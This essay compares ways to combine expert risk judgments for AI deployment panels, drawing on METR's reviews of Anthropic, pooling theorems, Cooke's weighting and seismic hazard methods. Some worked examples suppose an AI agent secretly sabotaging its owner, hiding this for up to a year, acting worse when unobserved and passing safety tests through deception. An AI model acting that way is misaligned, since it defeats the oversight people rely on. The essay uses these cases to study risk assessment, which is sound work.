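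METR had much more access for its other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. That possibility may be more useful to anyone planning safeguards for later models than the conclusion that the risk was low.

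On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore received a verdict without most of the reasons for it. Pettit objects to this situation because it leaves outsiders unable to dispute those reasons.

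A defender of conclusion votes could answer that some reasons have to stay secret, and that an informed reviewer's verdict is then the best the public can get. The public would have to rely on the reviewers' access and independence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and argued that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Such arrangements make a bare verdict more trustworthy, but competitors and regulators still don't learn from it which weakness to look for in other models.

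### Agreement for incompatible reasons

A unanimous verdict can be fragile. Suppose a system will cause serious harm only if the model is capable of a certain attack and the monitoring misses it. One reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance the model is capable, but the monitoring would miss 80% of such attacks. Another thinks there is an 80% chance the model is capable, but the monitoring would miss only 1%. Both put the risk at 0.8%. If each would accept a risk of up to 1.5%, both vote to approve.

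The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". He was criticising the Pareto principle, a common principle in economics that society should prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. Mongin argued that the principle is much less compelling when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. The two reviewers disagree about both the model and the monitoring, and reach the same verdict only because their disagreements cancel out.

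New evidence against either reason can break the agreement.

| Evidence | First reviewer's risk | Second reviewer's risk | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.8% | 0.8% | Both approve |
| The model is capable | 80% | 1% | One approves, one rejects |
| The monitoring misses half of attacks | 0.5% | 40% | One approves, one rejects |
| Both of these findings | 50% | 50% | Both reject |

The panel has reason to worry even without new evidence. If the first reviewer is right about the monitoring and the second is right about the model, the risk is 64%. Neither reviewer believes this, so a count of their verdicts won't show it, but they would see it as soon as they compared their reasons.

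Reviewers can reach real agreement for different reasons. If one trusts the safeguards, another trusts the monitoring, and neither distrusts the other layer, their agreement may be stronger than if they had both relied on the same evidence. METR's agreement with Anthropic in May 2026 was more like this. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff, METR relied on its own tests and the model's public record, and these sources did not contradict each other. But the tally is the same whether the agreement is real or spurious, so a panel has to collect its members' reasons, and perhaps publish them, before anyone can tell which it is.

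### Risk estimates and acceptability thresholds

An expert who votes on whether to approve a system judges both how likely the system is to cause harm and how high a likelihood is acceptable. In *Scientific expertise and risk aggregation*, Boyer-Kassem (2019) represents each expert by a risk estimate and an acceptability threshold, the highest probability of a given harm at which the expert would still approve. The expert votes to approve if the estimate is no higher than the threshold. The paper models disagreements that remain after discussion, for instance about whether to authorise a drug, as differences in the experts' estimates, thresholds or both.

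Suppose three experts estimate the risk of a catastrophe at 1%, 1% and 10%, and each approves a system only if the risk is below 1.5%. They approve the system two to one, although their mean estimate is 4%. The result would be the same if the third expert's estimate were 2% or 90%.

Suppose instead that all three experts estimate the risk at 2%, but two have a threshold of 3% and one has a threshold of 1%. The vote is again two to one for approval. The experts on the first panel disagree about the facts, so more testing might resolve their disagreement. Those on the second disagree only about how much risk is tolerable, which more testing would not settle. A company or regulator that receives only the tally cannot tell which kind of disagreement the panel had.

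A panel can also approve a system even though its members, taken together, estimate a higher risk than they tolerate.

| | Risk estimate | Acceptability threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1% | 2% | Approve |
| Expert 2 | 4% | 5% | Approve |
| Expert 3 | 5% | 1% | Reject |
| Median | 4% | 2% | Approve, two to one |

If the panel took the median risk estimate and the median threshold separately, it would reject the system. It would also reject the system if it used means, which are about 3.3% for the risk and 2.7% for the threshold. This resembles the discursive dilemma, except that one question is now about fact and the other about value. Expert 2's vote to approve depends on an unusually high tolerance for risk, but it counts as much as a vote from someone who thinks the system is nearly harmless.

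Boyer-Kassem argues that majority rule, which expert panels often use, has significant drawbacks. Yet an earlier draft, *Scientific expertise, risk assessment, and majority voting* (Boyer-Kassem 2016), defended it as robust. The example with the 10% estimate shows one way a majority vote can be robust. When an odd number of experts share a threshold, a majority vote gives the same result as comparing their median estimate with that threshold. The median here is 1%, and it stays there however far the third expert exaggerates. If the panel used the mean instead, a careless or dishonest third expert could block the system alone by reporting any figure above 2.5%.

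This is a good reply when the panel has reason to think the outlying expert is careless or dishonest. It is less convincing when that expert may have noticed something the others missed. Suppose the panel knows that either the two experts who say 1% or the one who says 10% must be right. If the dissenter is right with probability *w*, the overall risk is 10*w* + (1 − *w*) percent, which exceeds 1.5% when *w* is above about 5.6%. So the majority's approval is safe by its own standard only if the panel is more than 94% sure that the dissenter is wrong. A two-to-one vote can't justify that much confidence, so the panel would have to examine the dissenter's reasons.

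Anthropic's staff survey, which METR criticised in May 2026, had a related problem. The company asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer they could give was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the company could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

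Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but five had first answered differently. METR noted that three of them had called it likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR later learned that one of them had never directly answered the question again. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR thought an accurate summary would have reported 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer.

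AI experts are well placed to estimate risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear. METR mostly respects this distinction in its reviews. When it agrees that a risk is low, it is not necessarily agreeing that the company should deploy the model. Under Anthropic's policy, its executives make that decision, and the company explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The people who decide how much risk is acceptable therefore work for a company that profits when deployment is approved. Anthropic itself thinks that third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

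It would be better for a public authority to set the threshold before the panel meets, after hearing from experts about the possible harms and from the people who would bear them. The panel would then vote only on whether the risk was below it. That would prevent one expert's tolerance for risk from cancelling out another's alarm, and some experts may find it easier to say that a risk is below 1.5% than to give an exact figure. But the panel in the first example would still approve the system two to one, because a vote against counts the same whether the expert estimates the risk at 2% or 90%.

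## The case for averaging experts' probabilities

Supporters of pooling want a panel to combine its members' probabilities directly, because a vote discards how sure each expert is. Stephen, Kannan and Salado (2024), in *Formal Inconsistencies of Expertise Aggregation Techniques Commonly Employed in Engineering Teams*, describe three aviation experts who vote on whether a hazard is "major" and whether it is "frequent". They run into the same dilemma as the three reviewers. "Frequent" means more than 100 times a year, so an expert who expected the hazard 90 times a year and one who expected it once in 20 years would both have to vote no.

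Pivato (2008), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Probabilistic Judgement Aggregation*, argues that yes-or-no logic suits only people who are certain of their answers. When experts contradict one another, at least one of them is wrong and shouldn't have been certain. But the discursive dilemma can return if a panel pools probabilities and then rounds them. In Pivato's example, three jurors judge whether carbon dioxide will reach a given level, whether that level would bring a given amount of warming, and whether the warming will happen.

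| | Carbon dioxide reaches the level | If it does, the warming follows | The warming happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | 95% | 95% | 89% |
| Juror 2 | 95% | 11% | 5% |
| Juror 3 | 11% | 95% | 5% |
| Mean | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The averages are consistent as probabilities, since two claims can each be 67% likely when there is only a 33% chance that both are true. But if the jury rounds each average to yes or no, it accepts both claims and rejects what follows from them. Pivato thinks this rounding is usually unnecessary. A safety panel must decide yes or no at the end, when it compares the pooled risk with an acceptability threshold, but it can leave the premises as probabilities.

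### The main pooling rules

The panel's verdict can depend on which aggregation rule is used. The table shows the results of five rules for the earlier panel, whose members put the risk of a catastrophe at 1%, 1% and 10%. The experts' probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, and each expert's odds are o = p/(1 − p).

| Rule | Formula | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (linear pooling with equal weights) | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 4% |
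| Median | The middle value, in order of size | 1% |
| Normalised geometric mean (logarithmic pooling) | G/(G + H), where G = (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) and H = ((1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ))^(1/n) | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | O/(1 + O), where O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) | 2.2% |
| Performance-weighted mean | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights from a test that add up to 1 | 6.4% if the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 |

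At a threshold of 1.5%, the panel would approve the system if it used the median and reject it under the other rules. At 3%, it would also approve the system under logarithmic pooling.

Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each possible outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the geometric means are 2.15% for a catastrophe and 95.9% for no catastrophe. They add up to about 98.1%, so the pooled probability of a catastrophe is 2.15 divided by 98.1, or 2.2%. For a yes-or-no question, the geometric mean of odds always gives the same answer as logarithmic pooling. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, both amount to averaging the experts' log-odds, the logarithms of their odds.

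### What averaging guarantees

The main argument for the arithmetic mean is a piece of algebra. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the squared error, also called the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. For any set of forecasts,

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the experts − variance of their forecasts.

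Suppose two experts give probabilities of 10% and 50% to an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.5² = 0.25, which average 0.53. The mean forecast is 30%, and its squared error is 0.7² = 0.49. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the forecasts, since each is 0.2 away from the mean and 0.2² = 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the experts' squared errors average 0.13 and the mean's is 0.09, so the difference is again 0.04.

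The identity holds because each expert's difference from the outcome is the expert's difference from the mean plus the mean's difference from the outcome. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, but the cross terms cancel when we average over the panel, since the experts' differences from the mean add up to zero. The variance can't be negative, so the mean never scores worse than the experts do on average, and it scores better whenever they disagree.

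The mean is guaranteed to beat only the experts' average score, not every expert's score. The expert who said 50% had an error of 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the mean. Whenever experts disagree about a yes-or-no event, at least one of them beats the mean, but nobody knows beforehand which one. Averaging also doesn't help with a mistake that everyone shares. If all the experts say 1% and the catastrophe happens, the variance is zero and the panel's error is as large as each expert's.

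Logarithmic pooling doesn't offer even this guarantee, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes. It combines the forecasts of 10% and 50% into 25%. If the event happens, the squared error is 0.5625, which is worse than the experts' average error of 0.53. The pooled forecast does better if the event doesn't happen, with an error of 0.0625 compared with 0.09 for the mean forecast.

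The same paper points out an advantage of averaging log-odds when one forecast is uninformative. Its AI system records a failed attempt at a forecast as 50%, which is log-odds of zero. Human experts may also say 50% when they have no idea. If four experts say 1% and a fifth says 50%, the arithmetic mean is 10.8%, while averaging log-odds gives 2.5%. The lower figure is more sensible if the fifth expert was expressing ignorance, but not if that expert had found a serious flaw. A panel can't tell which method to use without asking the expert what the 50% meant.

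### Dietrich and List's theorems

Christian List, who proved the impossibility theorem with Pettit, later studied pooling with Franz Dietrich. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (2017), they ask which rules satisfy two requirements. Independence requires the group's probability for each event to depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Consensus preservation requires the group to be certain of anything that every expert is certain of. Stronger versions of consensus preservation also protect certainties that the experts might hold but haven't stated.

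They prove that only linear pooling satisfies both requirements for a large class of agendas, which are the sets of events the group has to judge. The weaker the logical connections between the events, the stronger the version of consensus preservation the proof needs. The three-reviewer example, with its two premises and their conjunction, requires one of the stronger versions.

Other rules, such as taking the median, can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three experts consider three possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Each expert gives 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is 10%, so the panel's probabilities add up to only 30%. Linear pooling gives each outcome one third.

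The only rule that meets analogous requirements for yes-or-no judgments is dictatorship, in which the panel adopts one expert's judgments. Weighted averages are the only rules that meet the requirements for probabilities, and they can give every expert some influence. This is a strong argument for pooling probabilities over voting if a panel wants to treat each claim separately.

The theorem also limits how a panel can use expertise, because each expert must have the same weight on every claim. Suppose a panel relies entirely on its monitoring specialist for the probability that the monitoring works, but weights that specialist and a colleague equally on whether the monitoring and the safeguards both work. The specialist gives 10% for the monitoring and 5% for both layers, and the colleague gives 90% and 85%. The panel would then give a 10% probability that the monitoring works and a 45%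 probability that both layers work, which is impossible.

Independence is also hard to defend for compound claims. When the panel estimates the chance that the safeguards and the monitoring both work, independence would forbid it to use its members' opinions about each. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) therefore requires independence only for the premises. The panel pools the probabilities of the premises, then derives its other probabilities from them using an estimate of how the premises are correlated. That estimate can also come from the experts.

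Linear pooling is then required only for the premises. If there are at least three premises, it is required even when they are logically unconnected, provided that the panel preserves every unanimous certainty, including certainties about compound claims. The panel can calculate the probability of the conclusion in another way. This is a probabilistic version of Pettit's premise-based method, and someone must still decide which claims count as premises.

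These theorems show what a panel must do if it accepts the requirements, but they don't show that its probabilities will be accurate. An earlier survey, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), concludes that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a good way of using evidence, which is a serious limitation for a safety panel. Averaging can also lose independence between events, so two layers of defence can look correlated in the average even if every expert thinks they are independent.

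### New evidence, vetoes and private information

Logarithmic pooling uses shared evidence more consistently. When a panel learns something new, it can pool its experts' probabilities and then update the result, or let each expert update and then pool. Logarithmic pooling gives the same answer in either order, a property called external Bayesianity.

Suppose the experts who said 10% and 50% were estimating the chance that a system is dangerous. A test then gives a result that is nine times as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one, so each expert should multiply their odds by nine.

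| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 30% becomes 79% | 50% and 90% average 70% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 25% becomes 75% | 50% and 90% pool to 75% |

Under the arithmetic mean, a company that controlled the release of the test result could lower the panel's final figure from 79% to 70% by disclosing it before the experts submitted their probabilities. Dietrich and List warn about such manipulation in their survey, and add that the person who times the disclosure might have good intentions.

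A drawback of logarithmic pooling is that if one expert gives a catastrophe zero probability, the pooled probability is also zero, even if the others think it likely. If another expert is certain that the catastrophe will happen, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. Dietrich and List avoid the problem by allowing only probabilities above zero, but very small probabilities can have nearly the same effect. If two experts say 10% and a third says one in a million, the arithmetic mean is 6.7%, while logarithmic pooling gives 0.23%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* presents this sensitivity as an advantage because it gives weight to experts' judgments that something is very unlikely. That makes sense if the third expert has proof that the catastrophe can't happen, but it is dangerous if the expert is merely overconfident.

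The arithmetic mean and logarithmic pooling both give the wrong probability when experts have separate evidence. Suppose two reviewers both start with a 1% probability that a system is dangerous, and each runs an independent test that raises it to 10%. Each result has multiplied the odds by 11, so a reviewer who knew both results would put the probability at 55%. Both averages give 10%, because they count the two tests as one. If the reviewers had started at 50% and each test had lowered the probability to 10%, the combined probability would be 1.2%.

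Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right rule depends on how the reports came about. The arithmetic mean is correct when exactly one of several interpretations applies and each is equally likely. The earlier calculation about the dissenter who said 10% was a weighted version of this, since it assumed that either the dissenter or the majority was right. Multiplying odds, with a correction for the shared starting point, is correct when the experts have independent evidence. Tammet and colleagues also found that different rules often gave the same yes-or-no decision at a threshold of 50% while their probabilities differed considerably. Checking only whether a panel's past decisions were right may therefore not show which rule it should use. A panel could learn more by asking its members what evidence they relied on and what probability they started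 from.

### How Cooke's test questions set the weights

Panels can also give more weight to experts who have proved accurate. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model, which Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*. Experts answer the questions the panel cares about and calibration questions, whose answers they don't know but the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

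Analysts score each expert's statistical accuracy by calculating how likely the results would be if the expert's probabilities were right. On ten calibration questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss about one answer. The chance of missing three or more is 0.07, and the chance of missing five or more is 0.002. The full score also checks how often the truth falls below the expert's medians.

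Analysts also give each expert an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and multiply it by the accuracy score. Accuracy affects the product much more, because within a panel information scores usually differ by a factor of about three and accuracy scores by a factor of thousands or more. So an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges. Analysts give no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff, and average the other experts' probability distributions, weighting each by the product of that expert's scores.

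In one study, nine experts estimated the damage that invasive species brought by ships had caused in the Great Lakes. Their accuracy scores on calibration questions ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. An equal-weight average of all nine scored 0.044. An average weighted by performance used only two of the experts and scored 0.928 on the same questions. Across 33 studies, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05, although all were established in their fields. Colson and Cooke also report that experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication records, but not accuracy.

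Calibration questions have to resemble the questions the panel cares about, because experts' performance on general knowledge doesn't predict their performance in their own field. The Great Lakes experts could predict figures for fish catches and sport fishing spending that official reports would soon publish. An AI panel could predict how many simulated attacks a company's monitoring will catch next month. That would show which experts understand the monitoring. It wouldn't show which of them can judge whether a real attack would lead to catastrophe, and there are no past AI catastrophes to test that judgment against.

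A record of safe operation would only slowly reveal which experts estimate risk more accurately. If each deployment carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, about 300 independent deployments would still have a 5% chance of passing without one. By then, the systems would probably have changed too much for the record to be a fair test. Colson and Cooke add that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, as the misuse of an AI model does.

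### Evidence on accuracy

Performance weights seem to help when suitable calibration questions exist. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analysed 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were slightly better on statistical accuracy. They also shuffled answers among the experts within each panel and found that the real differences between experts were much too large to be luck.

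They then compared ways of producing a single best estimate. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.46 times as large as taking the median of their averaged distributions, and 1.65 times as large as when those distributions were weighted by the experts' performance. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for their uncertainty and using it. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, and the answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

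Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that errors in single-number estimates are often so extreme that adding experts makes the average worse. When experts give probability distributions instead, larger and more diverse panels do better. This matters for safety panels that estimate quantities such as the cost of a cyberattack, because one extreme estimate can dominate the average.

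For yes-or-no events, the choice between simple rules for combining forecasts seems to matter less. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts from an AI system on each question. A single forecast scored 0.1182, where lower is better. The mean scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts 0.1142, so nearly all the benefit came from combining forecasts, whichever rule was used. An AI "supervisor" that investigated disagreements between the forecasts did substantially better than the mean, which suggests that the reasons for a disagreement contain information that an average loses. Ten forecasts from one system may share more errors than ten human experts would.

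Selecting forecasters can improve an average too. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) tested averages of the top third or two thirds of 30 forecasts on each question, ranked by signals such as past accuracy and the quality of written explanations. Signals about a forecaster's general quality were consistently more useful than signals about a single forecast.

Some researchers recommend extremizing, which means making a pooled forecast more extreme because the experts may have different evidence. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal, and proposes moving it away from the overall average outcome. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) instead defines extremizing as moving a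 probability towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer. For the type of average it studies, a small move is more likely to help than to harm. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum discussion, cites an estimate that the best extremizing factor for one set of forecasts was between 1.161 and 3.921.

For rare catastrophes, these two definitions can move an estimate in opposite directions. Doubling the log-odds of the panel's 2.2% estimate lowers it to 0.05%. But if similar systems cause a catastrophe only 0.1% of the time, moving the estimate further from that base rate would raise it. A correction that improves scores on ordinary questions could therefore make a safety panel much too confident.

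The closest test involving catastrophic risk is a 2022 forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part and that 38 short-term questions had been resolved by mid-2025. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, were about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. The median forecast was no more accurate than extending past trends.

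Many of those questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so the lowest probability got the best score, even if it was a guess. The organisers also found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the results don't show whether the more worried or the less worried participants deserve more weight.

The Brier score is a poor measure of accuracy on small probabilities. If the true risk is 1%, an expert who says 0.1% has an expected score only 0.000081 worse than one who says 1%. Saying 50% when the true chance is 60% worsens the expected score by 0.01, over a hundred times as much. An aggregation rule could therefore underestimate every catastrophic risk tenfold and still rank near the top of a forecasting tournament.

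## The case for reporting disagreement unresolved

In 1996 *Climatic Change* published a study that combined experts' judgments into probabilities of sea-level rise. In the same issue, Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that combining them is rarely appropriate when the experts hold different models of how the world works. Each expert's figures follow from that expert's model, but the average of those figures may not follow from any model. Keith thought a decision-maker would do better to work out what follows from each model and see whether the differences matter.

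Suppose two groups of experts estimate how long an AI agent working on a computer with little supervision could sabotage its owner before anyone noticed. One group thinks someone would detect the sabotage from the agent's activity logs within a day. The other thinks a capable agent could hide it for a year. The average is about six months, which neither group believes. A company that prepared for six months of sabotage would waste money if the first group was right and be underprepared if the second was.

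Supporters of pooling can reply that the problem is averaging single numbers. Pooling the groups' full probability distributions would preserve two peaks, one at a day and one at a year. Tammet and colleagues' defence of the arithmetic mean would also apply, provided that each model was equally likely to be right. But pooling two models requires knowing how likely each is to be true, and panels usually just count the experts on each side. Keith objected to this as well, because the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. Experts may have learned from the same teachers or relied on the same data, and whoever chooses the panel can change the count.

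### One deployment decision under two models

A company wants to sell an AI agent that can run software and spend money unattended. A regulator will accept up to a 1.5% risk of catastrophe and asks a panel for advice. Half the experts think the danger comes from malicious customers, and the other half think it comes from misalignment, meaning that the agent may pursue aims its developers never intended. The company proposes to vet its customers. It could also make the agent ask the customer's staff for permission before any risky action, which would restrain the agent but not a malicious customer.

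| Plan | Risk according to the misuse school | Risk according to the misalignment school | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Vetted customers only | 0.4% | 4% | 2.2% |
| Permission for risky actions | 4% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Both measures | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If the panel reports only a 2.2% risk for the company's plan, the company learns that it has failed but not why. The separate figures show that vetting fully addresses one school's concerns but none of the other's, so the company knows what to add. If the panel had assessed all four plans, the means would also have identified the best one. The separate figures are most useful before anyone knows which plans to consider.

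Reporting disagreement unresolved keeps the verdict from depending on who is invited to the panel. With two misuse experts and one misalignment expert, the mean estimate of the risk of selling to vetted customers is 1.6%, and the regulator rejects the plan. Adding a third misuse expert lowers the mean to 1.3%, and the regulator approves the plan, although nobody has learned anything new about the agent.

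If the misalignment school is right with probability *w*, the overall risk is 0.4 + 3.6*w* percent, which passes 1.5% when *w* is about 31%. A regulator who sees both figures therefore only needs to judge whether *w* is above or below that level. An experiment could change that judgment, because only the misalignment school expects the agent to behave worse when it seems that nobody is watching.

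### Minority reports and earthquake studies

A panel that has to give a verdict without persuading every member can publish it with a minority report. In the report, the dissenters explain which claim or inference they reject and why, and the majority can answer in the same document. If the three reviewers in the first example approved the system by voting on each premise, two would dissent, one over the monitoring and one over the safeguards. Readers would see that the panel had approved a system most of its members thought unsafe. Anthropic's decision to publish critical reviews beside its own risk report served a similar purpose.

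After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated it, wrote a separate appendix on the Space Shuttle's reliability. He found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any flight anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher estimates coming from engineers and the lower ones from managers. The arithmetic mean of those two figures is about 1 in 200 and the geometric mean about 1 in 3,200. Neither average would have shown that engineers thought a loss was up to a thousand times more likely than managers did. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*.

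Seismologists have developed a more elaborate method. In the 1980s, two large studies gave very different estimates of the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States. American agencies and the electricity industry appointed the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out what had gone wrong. It concluded in 1997 that the problems lay more in how such studies handled their experts than in the seismology.

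In SSHAC's procedure, resource experts present data, proponents argue for particular models, and evaluators question them at a series of workshops. The evaluators must treat their own favourite models like any other. They then build a logic tree in which each fork is a disputed question, such as how large an earthquake a fault can produce, and each branch is a defensible answer with a weight attached. Every path through the tree leads to one estimate of the hazard, so the study ends with a spread of estimates as well as a mean. Peer reviewers follow the work from the start and can object if the evaluators neglect a serious model.

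The evaluators aim to represent the "centre, body and range" of technically defensible interpretations. Roughly, the centre is the best-supported estimate, the body is where most of the weight lies, and the range extends to the most extreme estimates that anyone can still defend. In 1997 the committee referred to the interpretations that the informed technical community would hold, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2012 guidance replaced that standard with technical defensibility. Under the newer standard, neither the fame nor the number of an interpretation's supporters is enough to decide whether it is included.

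The SSHAC method does resolve disagreement in one sense, because the evaluators choose weights and the tree yields a mean. But readers can see the weights, change them and recalculate. A panel on AI safety could copy the separation of roles quite easily, but choosing the weights would be harder. Seismologists can test their models against centuries of earthquake records, whereas an evaluator weighting the misalignment school would have some experiments and a lot of argument.

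### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Weights on a logic tree are still probabilities, and *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that probability is often the wrong tool for AI risk because it mixes randomness with ignorance. Suppose a die has three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. Only one side certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides certainly don't, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, based on the visible sides, but that number wouldn't tell the listener that half the die was hidden.

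Lohn wants experts to give three numbers that add up to one: how strongly the evidence points to a catastrophe, how strongly it points away from one, and how much they don't know. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is one minus the second. Lohn calculates an expert's probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves out the expert's ignorance. A probability of 25% could therefore come from an expert who gives 0.25 for, 0.75 against and 0 for ignorance, or from one who gives 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996.

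In a study that Lohn cites, a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. The two groups could in principle have the same Belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics also saw substantial evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group saw almost none. Lohn thinks their Beliefs probably did differ, judging by the arguments each group found persuasive. But the concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, and the two percentages can't show how much of the gap came from that.

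The regulator's panel could apply the method to the plan to sell only to vetted customers. These numbers give the same probabilities as before.

| | Evidence for catastrophe (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse school | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Misalignment school | 0.4% | 9.6% | 90% | 4% | 90.4% |

The schools agree about the case for expecting a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence of safety. The misuse school relies on tests that the agent has passed, and the misalignment school thinks a deceptive agent would have passed them too. The regulator also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. If it limits Belief to 1.5%, it can approve the sale on either school's figures. If it limits Plausibility to 1.5%, the company must produce almost conclusive evidence of safety, and the regulator would have to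 block the sale on the misalignment school's figures.

Lohn also explains how to combine experts' numbers, using an example in which two experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. The method becomes less reliable at this step. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both multiply the experts' numbers together, assuming that each expert brings independent evidence. The product of one expert's evidence for a catastrophe and another's evidence against it counts as conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule adds it to ignorance.

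| What the analyst assumes about the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| It is evidence against a catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| It is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

So the same two statements can produce almost any level of alarm, depending on the analyst's choices. Lohn admits the variety of rules and results is an important shortcoming, and recommends logarithmic pooling instead when experts have interpreted the same evidence differently.

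The rules can also erase the ignorance that the method was meant to show. For the two schools, Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of about 0.36%. Yager's rule gives the same Belief and a Plausibility of 0.8%. The regulator would approve the plan under either limit, because both rules count an admission of ignorance as an absence of evidence, and the more confident school's judgment fills the gap. If an analyst decided that the misuse school was only 30% reliable, Plausibility under Dempster's rule would rise to 63%. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whom Lohn cites on such paradoxes, imagined one doctor who is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another who is 99% sure of concussion. Each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Under Dempster's rule, the patient certainly has a tumour, because that is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

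A panel can avoid all this by publishing each expert's three numbers without combining them. Lohn's main recommendation doesn't require a combination rule either. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and that it won't. Lohn concedes that the answers may be no more accurate than probabilities, and analysts have had less practice at giving them.

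### How the UN panel and the AI Safety Report handle dissent

The largest official attempt to report disagreement about AI is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 experts in February 2026, with a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreements. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, presents their first findings. According to its disclaimer, the content represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member is expected to endorse every point.

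Readers can't tell from this how many members support each finding. As with the ten reviewers who each rejected a different premise, each sentence could have majority support even if no member accepts all of them. No named member dissents in the chapters of findings. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel explains how members were chosen and requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, but gives no rule for what happens when they disagree.

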